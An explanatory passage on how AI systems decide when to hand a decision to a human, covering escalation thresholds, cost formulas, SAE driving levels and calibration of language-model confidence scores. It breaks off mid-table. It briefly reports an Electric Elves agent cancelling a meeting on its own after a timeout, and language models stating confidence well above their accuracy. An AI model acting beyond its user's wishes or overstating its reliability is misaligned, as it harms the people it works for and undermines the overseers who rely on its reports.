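# Setting and adjusting the point at which an AI system hands over to a human

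## What is handed over, to whom and when

Many AI systems act on their own most of the time but pass a decision, or control of a machine, to a person at certain points. Software that pays a company's invoices holds some of them for an accountant to review. A car that drives itself through a motorway traffic jam signals the person in the driving seat to take the wheel when the traffic clears. Engineers have studied such handovers since at least the 1970s, first for remote-controlled undersea vehicles and later for office software, cars and AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as email or a command line). In all these fields, a system that hands over too seldom makes mistakes that a person would have stopped, but handing over too often takes up the time of the people whose work the system should lighten.

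An *escalation* happens when the system passes a decision to a person instead of acting on it. Before acting, the system typically estimates its chance of being right, called its confidence, and it escalates if that confidence is below the *escalation threshold*. At a threshold of 90%, a payment with 85% confidence goes to a person and a payment with 95% confidence goes out. Raising the threshold produces more escalations. The right threshold depends a good deal on what the person is asked to do and on whether anything happens while they decide.

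### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a *reviewer* judges a case while the action is on hold. Suppose the invoice software receives a bill from a familiar supplier with an unfamiliar bank account. The software holds the payment and puts it in a queue, and an accountant rings the supplier before approving or refusing it. The accountant can start with no knowledge of the case, look up old invoices and ask a colleague. The supplier may charge for late payment, but the charge usually grows slowly. If nobody looks at the queue for a day, the *fallback action* (what the system does when nobody responds) is just to leave the bill unpaid.

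An *operator* gets no such pause, because the system is still running when the operator takes over. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, gives a typical case. An automated feature is driving a car through a traffic jam when it reaches a crash scene it cannot handle. It signals to the person in the driving seat, who takes over and steers around the crash. The signal is a *takeover request*, which SAE calls a "request to intervene". A car of this type can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, and in that time the operator has to look up, work out what is going on and choose what to do. The fallback action is also harder to choose than for an invoice, because a car that stops in a live lane creates a new danger.

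A *supervisor* watches a system that acts without requesting approval, and interrupts it when something looks wrong. Users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, can drift into this role. By default, they must approve each command or file change before the agent carries it out, which makes them reviewers. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Some let the actions through automatically and watch instead. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, an Anthropic study found that experienced users let the agent work for long stretches without approving each step, but interrupt it more often when something seems unusual. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from the same study that new users approve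 everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give the agent more freedom, but it described the rise in interruptions as slight. The interruption findings measure only how often users step in, and a user who does so often can still miss a command that should have been stopped.

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of supervisory jobs that combined "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". People in such jobs tend to lose track of what the system is doing.

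### What sets off a handover

Some designers have used low confidence, the obvious trigger, as the only reason to hand over a decision. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) cites one earlier technique that forced the software to give up a decision whenever its uncertainty was high. That rule ignores the stakes, so it treats a $40 payment and a $4 million payment the same if the system is 97% sure of both. Other designers cited in the paper therefore transferred control if a mistake by the machine could do significant harm.

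Whether an action can be undone matters as well as its size. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) suggest that a personal assistant with access to its user's calendar and email could be allowed to reschedule a routine appointment without asking, but perhaps not to cancel an important meeting. Rules like this can also be expressed as confidence thresholds. A firm that sends every payment above $50,000 to an accountant has in effect set the threshold for those payments above 100%, so no level of confidence lets the system act alone.

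Some tasks lie outside the system's remit. SAE International uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving feature is designed to work, such as certain types of road, speeds, weather and the presence of lane markings. A car with the traffic-jam feature has to monitor those limits and request a takeover before it crosses them. A software agent's remit often depends on permission. Mirsky and colleagues point out that a user may authorise an agent to gather information while expecting to keep the consequential decisions, and that people usually state the result they want far more explicitly than the authority they are granting. High confidence doesn't establish that an agent has permission, because it can be right about how to do something that nobody wanted it to do.

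A failure can also trigger a handover. One fault may be enough, as when a car's radar sensor stops detecting objects ahead. In other cases, each step looks acceptable and only the repetition reveals the problem. Scerri and colleagues built an office system called Electric Elves, in which a software agent managed each researcher's meetings. One agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else at the meeting. A limit on repeated delays would have brought in a person after the third or fourth.

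The person can also take over without the system asking. Under SAE's definitions, the traffic-jam car must disengage immediately when its user requests it, while a more highly automated car may delay doing so. Users of Electric Elves asked for certain decisions always to come to them, and the developers added constraints that guaranteed this.

Designers can combine several of these triggers in one comparison. Scerri and colleagues credit Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) with a rule that transfers control if the expected value of doing so exceeds that of acting alone. Designers can derive a threshold formula from this comparison once they know how much value is lost to an error and to a review.

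### Missed and needless escalations

A threshold can lead to a *missed escalation*, where the system mishandles a case it should have handed to a human, or a *needless escalation*, where it hands over a case it would have handled correctly. Mirsky and colleagues describe both problems for their personal assistant, which becomes less useful if it constantly asks for confirmation and takes actions its user did not expect if it has too much independence.

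In this invented example, the software receives 1,000 invoices in a week. If it handed none to a human, it would pay 960 correctly and 40 wrongly. The table shows the counts at a threshold of 80% before the arrow and 95% after it.

| | System would be right (960) | System would be wrong (40) |
|---|---|---|
| **System acts** | Correct payment: 925 → 796 | Missed escalation: 15 → 4 |
| **System escalates** | Needless escalation: 35 → 164 | Useful escalation: 25 → 36 |

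Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% doesn't change the software's answers, so the total in each column stays the same. It only moves the 140 invoices with a confidence between those two values from the upper row to the lower. Of these, 11 were errors and 129 were correct, so missed escalations fall by 11 and needless escalations rise by 129. Lowering the threshold again reverses both changes. No change to the threshold can reduce both counts. That requires software that makes fewer errors or a confidence score that better separates errors from correct answers. Whether preventing 11 wrong payments is worth 129 extra checks depends on what each costs.

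The lower right-hand cell also rests on the assumption that the accountant spots the error. Mirsky and colleagues note that escalation is ineffective if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to judge the case. An accountant with 200 invoices to check may well look less closely than one with 60. Suppose the accountant catches 22 of the 25 errors referred at the lower threshold but only 18 of the 36 referred at the higher one. The extra caution would then increase the number of wrong payments sent out from 18 to 22.

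The same table applies to a car, but timing also matters, because a takeover request that arrives too late for the operator to act on is little better than no request.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and asked how the operator's task changes with the degree of automation. They introduced a ten-level scale that researchers still cite. At the bottom the person does everything, and at the top the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. The middle of the scale matters most for handovers. At one level the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At the next it gives the person a limited time to veto and then goes ahead, so an action that would have been blocked by the person's inattention is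 now carried out.

A single scale cannot easily describe a system that does one part of a job alone and leaves another part to a person. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The invoice software might read and check every bill and propose a payment on its own, then wait for a person only at the last step. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the levels mainly by their effects on human performance, and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences would be.

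Both schemes can describe a division of labour that a designer fixes once. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) includes in its history of the field work on adaptive automation, in which the division shifts while the system runs. Researchers in robotics and software agents pursued a similar idea under the name *adjustable autonomy*. Electric Elves is one of the more instructive cases because its first version went badly. Each agent learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. If the user didn't answer, the agent waited indefinitely, and so did colleagues in a meeting room. The developers added a five-minute limit, after which the agent made the decision itself. One agent had good reason to ask its user about the group's weekly research meeting, but cancelled the meeting when the limit ran out.

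Scerri and colleagues responded by treating a handover as a planned sequence of moves. For the plan "ask the person, and decide alone if they have not answered by time *T*", the expected value is

$$EU=\int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_H(t)-W(t)]\,dt+[Q_A(T)-W(T)]\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt$$

Here *P(t)* is the probability density of an answer at time *t*, *Q_H* and *Q_A* are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and *W* is the loss from having waited. The first term covers the case where the person answers in time, and the second covers the case where they don't. If *Q_A* is very low because the agent might cancel an important meeting, then deciding alone at five minutes is a bad plan, however annoying the wait. The agent can also postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, which inconveniences everyone but gives the person more time to answer. A version built on this model ran around the clock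 for months and made many thousands of such choices. Its developers judged the choices consistently sensible, but they were assessing their own system in their own research group, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

SAE International issued its levels of driving automation in 2014 and revised them in 2021. They run from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation on any road a typical driver could manage). Handovers arise mostly at Levels 2, 3 and 4.

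| SAE level | Who watches the road | Who responds at the system's limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver, all the time | The driver, with or without a warning |
| 3, conditional automation | The system | The person in the driving seat, after a takeover request |
| 4, high automation | The system | The system, which can bring the car to a safe stop by itself |

A Level 2 driver is a supervisor in the sense used above. A Level 3 user is a standby operator, who need not watch the road but must stay ready to respond to a request to take over. They should also notice an evident fault, such as a broken suspension part, even without a request. At Level 4, the car may still prompt a passenger to drive when the motorway ends, but if the passenger is asleep, it stops safely on its own.

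SAE International assigns these roles according to how the system is designed, not how the driver behaves. A driver who ignores the road in a Level 2 car still has the role of driver. The level therefore defines who is supposed to respond, but not whether they can. Their ability to respond matters most at Level 3, where a person is allowed to stop watching but may have to take over within seconds.

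Anyone who sets up a handover has to work through roughly these steps in order. They set a threshold by weighing the consequences of errors against the burden of review, check that the system's confidence scores match its actual accuracy, and find out which cases people judge better than the system. They keep the number of escalations within what reviewers can attend to. If the system is a moving machine, they also have to give the operator enough time to take control and help them understand the situation. They can then adapt the threshold to the individual and the circumstances, and adjust it as evidence comes in. Before relying on the handover, they test the whole process with real people and decide who is responsible for the result.

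## Setting the threshold from the costs of error and review

An agent that is about to pay an invoice can either pay it or pass it to an accountant. Each choice has an expected cost, meaning the average cost over many similar invoices. Suppose the agent is right with probability *p*, a wrong payment loses *L* dollars, and a correct one costs nothing. Then

$$\text{cost of acting}=(1-p)L$$

If the agent escalates, the firm pays *c* for the accountant's time whatever the answer turns out to be. The accountant also gets a fraction *h* of cases wrong, so

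$$\text{cost of escalating}=c+hL$$

Escalating is cheaper when *c* + *hL* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*. Dividing both sides by *L* and rearranging gives the rule: escalate when

$$p<1-h-\frac{c}{L}$$

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. It depends on the two costs only through their ratio, so an $8 review of a possible $200 loss has the same threshold as an $80 review of a possible $2,000 loss.

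DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove the version with a perfect reviewer. They show that 1 − *c*/*L* is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the system's confidence matches its true chance of being right. If every confidence score is three points too high, a threshold of 0.96 works like one of 0.93. (They also found that language models left to decide for themselves apply widely different thresholds.)

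The formula treats *h* as the same for every case, which fits a review where the accountant ignores the agent's answer and decides from scratch. With *h* at 5%, the threshold can't rise above 0.95, no matter how large the loss is. With this kind of review, an agent that is 96% sure should act even with a million dollars at stake, because the accountant is more likely to be wrong.

More often, the accountant can only approve or block a payment the agent has proposed. If they catch a share *k* of the agent's errors and rarely block a good payment, the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/(*kL*). For an accountant who catches 95% of errors, an $8 review and a $200 loss, the threshold is 0.958. With the same costs, the original formula gives 0.91 for a 5% error rate. So anyone measuring a reviewer's error rate needs to know whether it is a share of all cases reviewed or of the agent's mistakes.

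### A week of 10,000 invoices

In this invented example, an agent handles 10,000 invoices a week. A wrong payment costs $200 on average, including staff time to recover the money, and a review costs $8, or about ten minutes of an accountant's time. The threshold is 1 − 8/200 = 0.96 with a perfect reviewer and 0.91 with one who gets 5% of cases wrong. For simplicity, the agent's confidence is assumed to take only five values and to be accurate.

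| Agent's confidence | Invoices | Expected cost of paying each without review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 8,000 | $1 |
| 0.97 | 1,000 | $6 |
| 0.93 | 600 | $14 |
| 0.80 | 300 | $40 |
| 0.50 | 100 | $100 |

Paying every invoice without review costs $44,400 a week. Reviewing every invoice costs $80,000, even if the accountants never make a mistake. At a threshold of 0.96, the agent pays the first 9,000 invoices itself and escalates the other 1,000, and the total cost falls to $22,000.

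If the accountants get 5% of escalated invoices wrong, each escalation costs $18 ($8 of time plus 5% of $200), so the 600 invoices at 0.93 are now cheaper to pay than to review. Lowering the threshold from 0.96 to 0.91 cuts the firm's weekly cost from $32,000 to $29,600. The accountants' error rate, *h*, tends to rise with their workload, so the threshold and the error rate affect each other.

### Chow's rule and Horvitz's third option

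C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule decades before AI agents, in research on machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejecting a case and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. Hellman and Raviv's *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970) states the rule for a choice between two classes. The machine rejects an observation if the probability of the likelier class is below a threshold, and the relative costs of error and rejection determine the best threshold. The threshold must be at least 0.5 to reject anything, because the likelier of two classes always has a probability of at least 0.5. Chow's rule gives rejection a fixed cost, so it has no term for a reviewer's mistakes.

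Chow's machine has two options, but an assistant that volunteers its help can also do nothing. In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut estimated from the text of an email how likely the reader was to want an appointment or a look at their calendar. It could then go ahead, ask the reader first, or stay out of the way. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the software chooses the option with the highest expected utility. These utilities are invented:

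| | Reader wants an appointment | Reader doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Create it | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If *q* is the probability that the reader wants the appointment, the expected utility is *q* for creating it, 0.6 + 0.2*q* for asking, and 0.8 − 0.6*q* for doing nothing. Doing nothing is best when *q* is below 0.25, asking when it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and creating the appointment when it is above 0.75.

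The lower threshold matters for agents that make unrequested suggestions, because it stops them from asking about every remote possibility. It doesn't help with invoices, because somebody has to deal with each one, so the least certain cases still go to a person.

### Different actions, different losses

An agent in an accounts department does more than pay regular suppliers, and a mistake in one task can cost thousands of times more than a mistake in another. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes Chow's rule in a form that allows for this. It sets the cost of an error at 1 and lets the cost of rejection differ from case to case, which amounts to giving each case its own *c*/*L*. With invented figures and a perfect reviewer:

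| Action | Loss if wrong | Review cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| File an invoice under a spending category | $10 | $8 | 0.20 |
| Send a supplier a query | $40 | $8 | 0.80 |
| Pay a regular supplier | $200 | $8 | 0.96 |
| Pay into a newly changed bank account | $20,000 | $40 | 0.998 |

If the firm used a threshold of 0.96 for everything, it would spend $8 checking a spending category at 90% confidence, where the expected loss is $1. It would also let the agent pay into a changed account at 97% confidence, accepting an expected loss of $600 to save $40 on review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* gives another reason to use separate thresholds. Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and a separate threshold for each class did better in tests on remote-sensing images.

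*L* depends largely on what someone can undo afterwards. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four kinds: those that leave the world unchanged, those with an exact inverse, those that allow only costly compensation, and those that allow no compensation at all. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it doesn't reduce the loss from an irreversible one. Changing the tools does reduce that loss, for example by building in a way to compensate or by delaying irreversible steps. Suppose the firm holds payments to changed accounts for two days, and staff catch three-quarters of the wrong ones in that time. The average loss falls from $20,000 to $5,000 and the threshold from 0.998 to 0.992, so fewer payments need a phone call.

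### When a fixed rule does better

Many organisations skip the calculation for their most dangerous actions and always ask a human. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. It also calls continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system in which developers label each type of action in advance. The system always asks before an irreversible action such as uploading a file, and never asks before a harmless one such as scrolling. For actions that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model judges whether to ask.

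A fixed rule is better than a threshold when nobody can check the confidence score as precisely as the threshold requires. Suppose wrongly deleting a database costs $1 million and a review costs $8. The threshold is then 0.999992, which allows one error in 125,000 deletions. To be 95% sure that the agent's error rate is below that, a firm would need to see about 375,000 deletions in a row without a mistake. No firm is likely to have such a record, so it can't tell whether a score of 0.999995 is reliable, and it is better off paying $8 to have a human review every deletion.

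Fraud is another reason not to rely on the confidence threshold alone. A forged invoice that copies a supplier's usual layout can raise the agent's confidence, so the threshold works poorly against fraud, where the firm needs it most. A rule that sends every changed bank account to an accountant works however convincing the forgery is. But the accountant has to check the agent's proposal and be able to stop it. If they instead decided each case from scratch and got 5% wrong, always asking would add errors whenever the agent was right more than 95% of the time.

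Requiring human approval for every irreversible action is wasteful when the action is common and its consequences are small. Most emails can't be unsent, for example, but if an agent sends 2,000 routine confirmations a week, makes a mistake in one out of 500, and each mistake costs $20, the weekly loss is $80. Having a person approve them all at 50 cents each would cost $1,000.

People also disagree about which actions are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' tools into five classes. Their software asks for approval in the upper three and puts any action it doesn't recognise in the highest. They call an action fully reversible only if someone has recorded the earlier state, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. One of the two then reviewed 148 of these classifications with suggestions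 from an AI. The review matched the original label for 75 and gave a higher class to 67. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count outsiders who might see a change. The review wasn't independent, so it doesn't measure accuracy, but it suggests that a firm needs to define "irreversible" carefully before building a rule on it.

A rule applied to each action separately can also miss harm that builds up over several actions. An agent that may pay up to $10,000 without asking can send a fraudster five payments of $9,900. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approval should depend on the combined effect of an agent's actions. Thresholds have the same weakness if *L* covers only the next payment.

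Once an agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's software asks for approval before every later action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded agent runs and found 29 attacks that they could link to a particular action. Their software would have asked about all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have asked about 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. However, it would have asked about the 11 extra attacks only because it counts visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data, and nobody approved or refused anything in the replay. I think this suggests that tracking earlier actions can add very few requests for approval, but it doesn't prove that tracking stops attacks.

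### The cost of waiting

If *D* is the expected cost of the delay while an invoice waits in the queue, it simply adds to the cost of review:

$$p<1-h-\frac{c+D}{L}$$

Suppose an invoice waits two days on average and each day loses $2 of an early-payment discount. *D* is then $4, and the threshold for a regular supplier drops from 0.96 to 0.94 with a perfect reviewer. Now suppose the invoice is due today, and there is a 50% chance that nobody looks at it in time and the supplier charges a $60 late fee. *D* is then $30, and the threshold drops to 0.81. On the due date, the agent should therefore pay some invoices that it should have escalated a week earlier. A firm can avoid most of this by having the agent go through invoices as they arrive, when a delay still costs little.

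A short wait sometimes saves money, because a review costs more when it interrupts the person at a bad moment. Horvitz collected data from several LookOut users and found that they wanted to spend more time on longer emails before accepting help with scheduling. An accountant might likewise prefer to review 20 invoices together. If that cuts the cost of each review from $8 to $5 but adds a delay cost of $2, each escalation costs $7 and the threshold rises slightly, to 0.965.

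The extra term doesn't work as well for a car that needs its driver to take over. The time available affects how well the driver performs, so *h* changes with *D*.

### If nobody knows the costs

One objection is that firms don't know *L* and *c*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju concede that their result assumes known, fixed costs, and that real costs may be uncertain or depend on context. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that the cost of rejecting a case is hard to state when it is measured in different units from the cost of an error. For example, a hospital might have to compare a doctor's minutes with harm to a patient.

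The table below shows how much it matters in the invoice example if the firm sets its threshold using a bad guess for *L*. The true costs are still $200 and $8, and the reviewer is perfect.

| Firm's guess at *L* | Threshold | Invoices escalated | Actual weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.60 | 100 | $35,200 |
| $100 | 0.92 | 400 | $25,600 |
| $200 (correct) | 0.96 | 1,000 | $22,000 |
| $400 | 0.98 | 2,000 | $24,000 |
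| $2,000 | 0.996 | 10,000 | $80,000 |

Doubling the guess for *c* has the same effect as halving the guess for *L*, so a $16 review gives a threshold of 0.92 and a $4 review gives 0.98. If both guesses are off by a factor of two and both errors move the threshold the same way, it becomes 0.84 or 0.99. The weekly cost is no higher than with one wrong guess, because no invoices have a confidence between 0.84 and 0.92 or between 0.98 and 0.99.

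An error of a factor of two adds between $2,000 and $3,600 a week, compared with the $22,400 that having a threshold saves. Small errors cost little because they only affect cases near the correct threshold, where acting and escalating cost almost the same. An error of a factor of ten can cost far more. Guessing $2,000 sends even the 8,000 easiest invoices to the accountants, and the firm pays nearly twice what it would with no reviews at all. Before settling on a threshold, it is worth counting how many cases lie just above it.

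A firm that can't put a figure on the costs can choose a target instead. Franc and colleagues analyse two kinds of target: the firm can cap the error rate among the cases the system handles alone and escalate as few as possible, or it can fix the share of cases the system handles and minimise the errors among them. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a cut-off on expected loss, sometimes with a random choice for cases exactly at the cut-off. If the firm allows errors in 1% of the payments the agent makes alone, the agent can pay the 9,000 invoices with the highest confidence, which contain about 70 errors, and then about 333 of the 600 invoices at 0.93 confidence, picked at random. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) also avoids cost figures by limiting how often the system may reject.

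A target still implies a judgement about the costs. If the firm has its accountants review the 1,000 least certain invoices, it is setting the threshold somewhere between 0.93 and 0.97. At $8 a review, that makes sense only if a wrong payment costs between about $114 and $267. Horvitz makes the same point about LookOut, whose users could set the two thresholds directly. Their choice implied a set of utilities even if they had never thought about them. If the finance director thinks a wrong payment costs about $1,000, the firm is reviewing too few invoices by that estimate. The director's figure may include losses to suppliers that the firm left out, so the right threshold depends partly on who sets the costs.

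### Losses that an average hides

The cost formula uses only the average loss. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 wrong payments cost $100 each and the other one costs $100,100. The average is $200, so the threshold is still 0.96. The firm should give payments that could lose this much their own *L* if it can identify them in advance. Otherwise, it will probably get the average wrong too. At a threshold of 0.96, the agent makes about 70 wrong payments a week, or about 280 in the firm's first four weeks. There is a 76% chance that none of these is the expensive kind, in which case the firm would set *L* at $100 and lower its threshold to 0.92.

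Even a correct average treats a small chance of ruin as equal to frequent minor losses. Horvitz's utilities can express the difference, since a firm can rate bankruptcy as far worse than its dollar cost, but someone still has to choose that rating. Knowing that an action is reversible doesn't settle the choice either because, as Waghmare and Sufi note, an action that someone can later compensate for may still cause serious harm.

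A firm can instead limit the chance of ruin directly. Suppose an agent makes ten payments a week, and a mistake in any one of them would cost the firm $5 million and close it down. At 99.99% reliability, the chance of at least one mistake in a year is about 5%. Having an accountant check each payment for $40 is worthwhile, since the expected loss per payment is $500. If the accountant catches 95% of the errors, the yearly chance falls to about 0.26%.

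The expected loss per payment is now $25, so a second $40 check isn't worth paying for under the cost formula. But that check would cost only $20,800 a year and could bring the business's risk of closure down to about 0.013%. Many owners would pay for it, although the reduction would be smaller if the second accountant tended to miss the same errors as the first.

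## Checking the confidence scores the threshold relies on

A threshold of 0.96 works as intended only if the payments that the agent scores at 0.96 are correct about 96% of the time. This agreement between stated confidence and actual success is called *calibration*. Suppose the agent gives a score of 0.97 to the 600 invoices in the earlier example that should score 0.93. It then pays all of them without review, and the firm loses an extra $3,600 a week even though the threshold hasn't changed.

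People usually get a confidence score from a language model by asking for one, and the model generates the score as text, like the rest of its output. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model copies how people express certainty without having learned how often such claims prove correct.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, a firm takes a random sample of cases, has people establish the right answer to each, and groups the cases by the system's confidence. It then builds a reliability table that compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The sample has to include cases that the system handled alone. If the accountants only check escalated invoices, the firm has no evidence about scores above the threshold, where nobody reviews the payment.

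Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave AI agents folders of invented financial documents and asked them 41 questions, three times each. The agents had to state a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. These are the results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when the folder held only the documents needed for the answer:

| Model | Confidence band | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct |
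|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0–59 | 1 | 40% | 100% |
| Fable 5 | 60–79 | 5 | 71% | 80% |
| Fable 5 | 80–89 | 20 | 86% | 65% |
| Fable 5 | 90–100 | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90–100 | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer at least 90% confidence and got about one in six wrong. Fable 5's confidence was very close to its accuracy in its top confidence band, but it was overconfident in the band below. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, Fable 5's accuracy in the top band fell to 89%, while its mean confidence there barely changed. A firm should therefore measure calibration on the untidy cases its system will handle. The study is small, and an audit found that its automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so the models may be less overconfident than the table suggests.

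A common summary of such a table is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each band. Here it is 4.5 points for Fable 5 and 15.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the average can hide a problem near the threshold. A firm with a threshold of 0.85 would be relying on the band where Fable 5's scores were 21 points too high. The result also depends on where the bands begin and end, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. The *Brier score*, which doesn't use bands, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A perfect score is 0, and a system that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25.

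Bands near a high threshold need a lot of checking. If people check 100 invoices scored at 0.97 and find three errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from 1% to 8%. With 30 errors in 1,000, the range is still about 2% to 4%. But small mistakes this close to the threshold do little harm, as the invoice example showed.

### Calibration without discrimination

Calibrated scores can still be useless. Lin and colleagues give the example of a system that always gives its overall success rate as its confidence. The invoice agent would pay 97.8% of invoices correctly, so it could give every invoice a confidence of 0.978 and be perfectly calibrated. At a threshold of 0.96 it would pay everything, and the firm would be back to losing $44,400 a week instead of $22,000. The scores also have to rank correct answers above wrong ones. A standard measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that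 a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Scores can also rank cases fairly well while being badly miscalibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 unsolved geometry problems that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and then to attempt them. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). It solved 3 of the 61 problems it had rated below 70%, 3 of the 17 it had rated in the seventies, and 3 of the 9 it had rated at 80% or more. The AUROC was 0.71, which is a rough figure because there were so few successes and several had closely related proofs. Still, a mathematician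 choosing where to start would have done better with the scores than without them.

An escalation threshold needs confidence scores that are well calibrated and rank cases well. A firm can often fix poor calibration with labelled cases and some arithmetic, but fixing poor ranking requires a better model or a different source of confidence scores.

### Correcting the scores

*Temperature scaling* corrects a whole set of scores with one number, *T*. For a score *p* that the answer is right, it divides the logarithm of the odds by *T*:

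$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A *T* above 1 pulls scores towards 50%, which reduces overconfidence, and a *T* below 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%. The firm chooses the *T* that makes the outcomes of its labelled cases most probable, then tests the corrected scores on other labelled cases. For software that sorts things into many categories, the same division by *T* applies to the raw scores before they are converted to probabilities.

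For GPT-5.6 Sol in Sánchez's test, bringing 98.5% down to 82.9% requires a *T* of about 2.65. A stated 99% then becomes 85%, and a stated 90% becomes 70%. To exceed a threshold of 0.96 after correction, the model would have had to state more than 99.97%, which in whole numbers means 100%. The corrected scores would therefore send practically every answer to a person. On these figures, that is the right result, because the scores can't be used to identify a group of answers that is correct 96% of the time.

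Temperature scaling never moves a score across 50%, so it can't help with the geometry problems, where the model stated 52.5% on average in its lowest band and succeeded 5% of the time. Adding a constant to the right-hand side of the formula allows all the scores to shift down. A firm can also drop the formula and replace each score with the success rate observed in its band. Geometry scores below 70% would become 5%, those in the seventies 18%, and those of 80% or more 33%. This works for any pattern of error, but each band needs enough cases. The model rated only one problem at 90% and failed to solve it, which is too little evidence to conclude that a score of 90% means no chance of success.

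All these corrections assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones, so they need renewing when the work or the model changes.

### Do models escalate sensibly if left to decide?

Many agents never produce a confidence score. Instead, the developer tells the agent to ask a person when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this approach on eight language models from four families, using records of real human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. The researchers also used a set of moral dilemmas as a side check.

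Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received the case and a hint about accuracy, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had their loans approved, and made a prediction. In the second, it received its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy in the hint to measure how confident a model had to be before it acted. They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% as the model's implicit threshold.

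The thresholds ran from about 53% to more than 100%. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if its predictions were always right. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-mini's was 53% and the smaller GPT-5-nano's was 91%, while the larger Qwen3.5 model's was 25 points higher than the smaller one's. If a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, the best threshold is 75%. Acting at 60% accuracy is then, on average, 1.6 times as bad as escalating.

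To find out what the models assumed about their own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy hint and compared the new escalation rate with the earlier results. If a model escalated 30% of cases without a hint, and had also escalated 30% when the hint gave an accuracy of 85%, they took 85% as its estimate of itself. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of a model and a type of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low on one group of loans and 27 points too high on one group of comments. These estimates are weaker evidence than the range of thresholds because the method is indirect, and some models' escalation rates rose and fell irregularly as the stated accuracy increased, which makes it hard to infer an estimate from them.

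DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the behaviour. They told the models that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, let them reason at greater length, or did both. The table gives the share of choices that matched the best policy for that cost ratio:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
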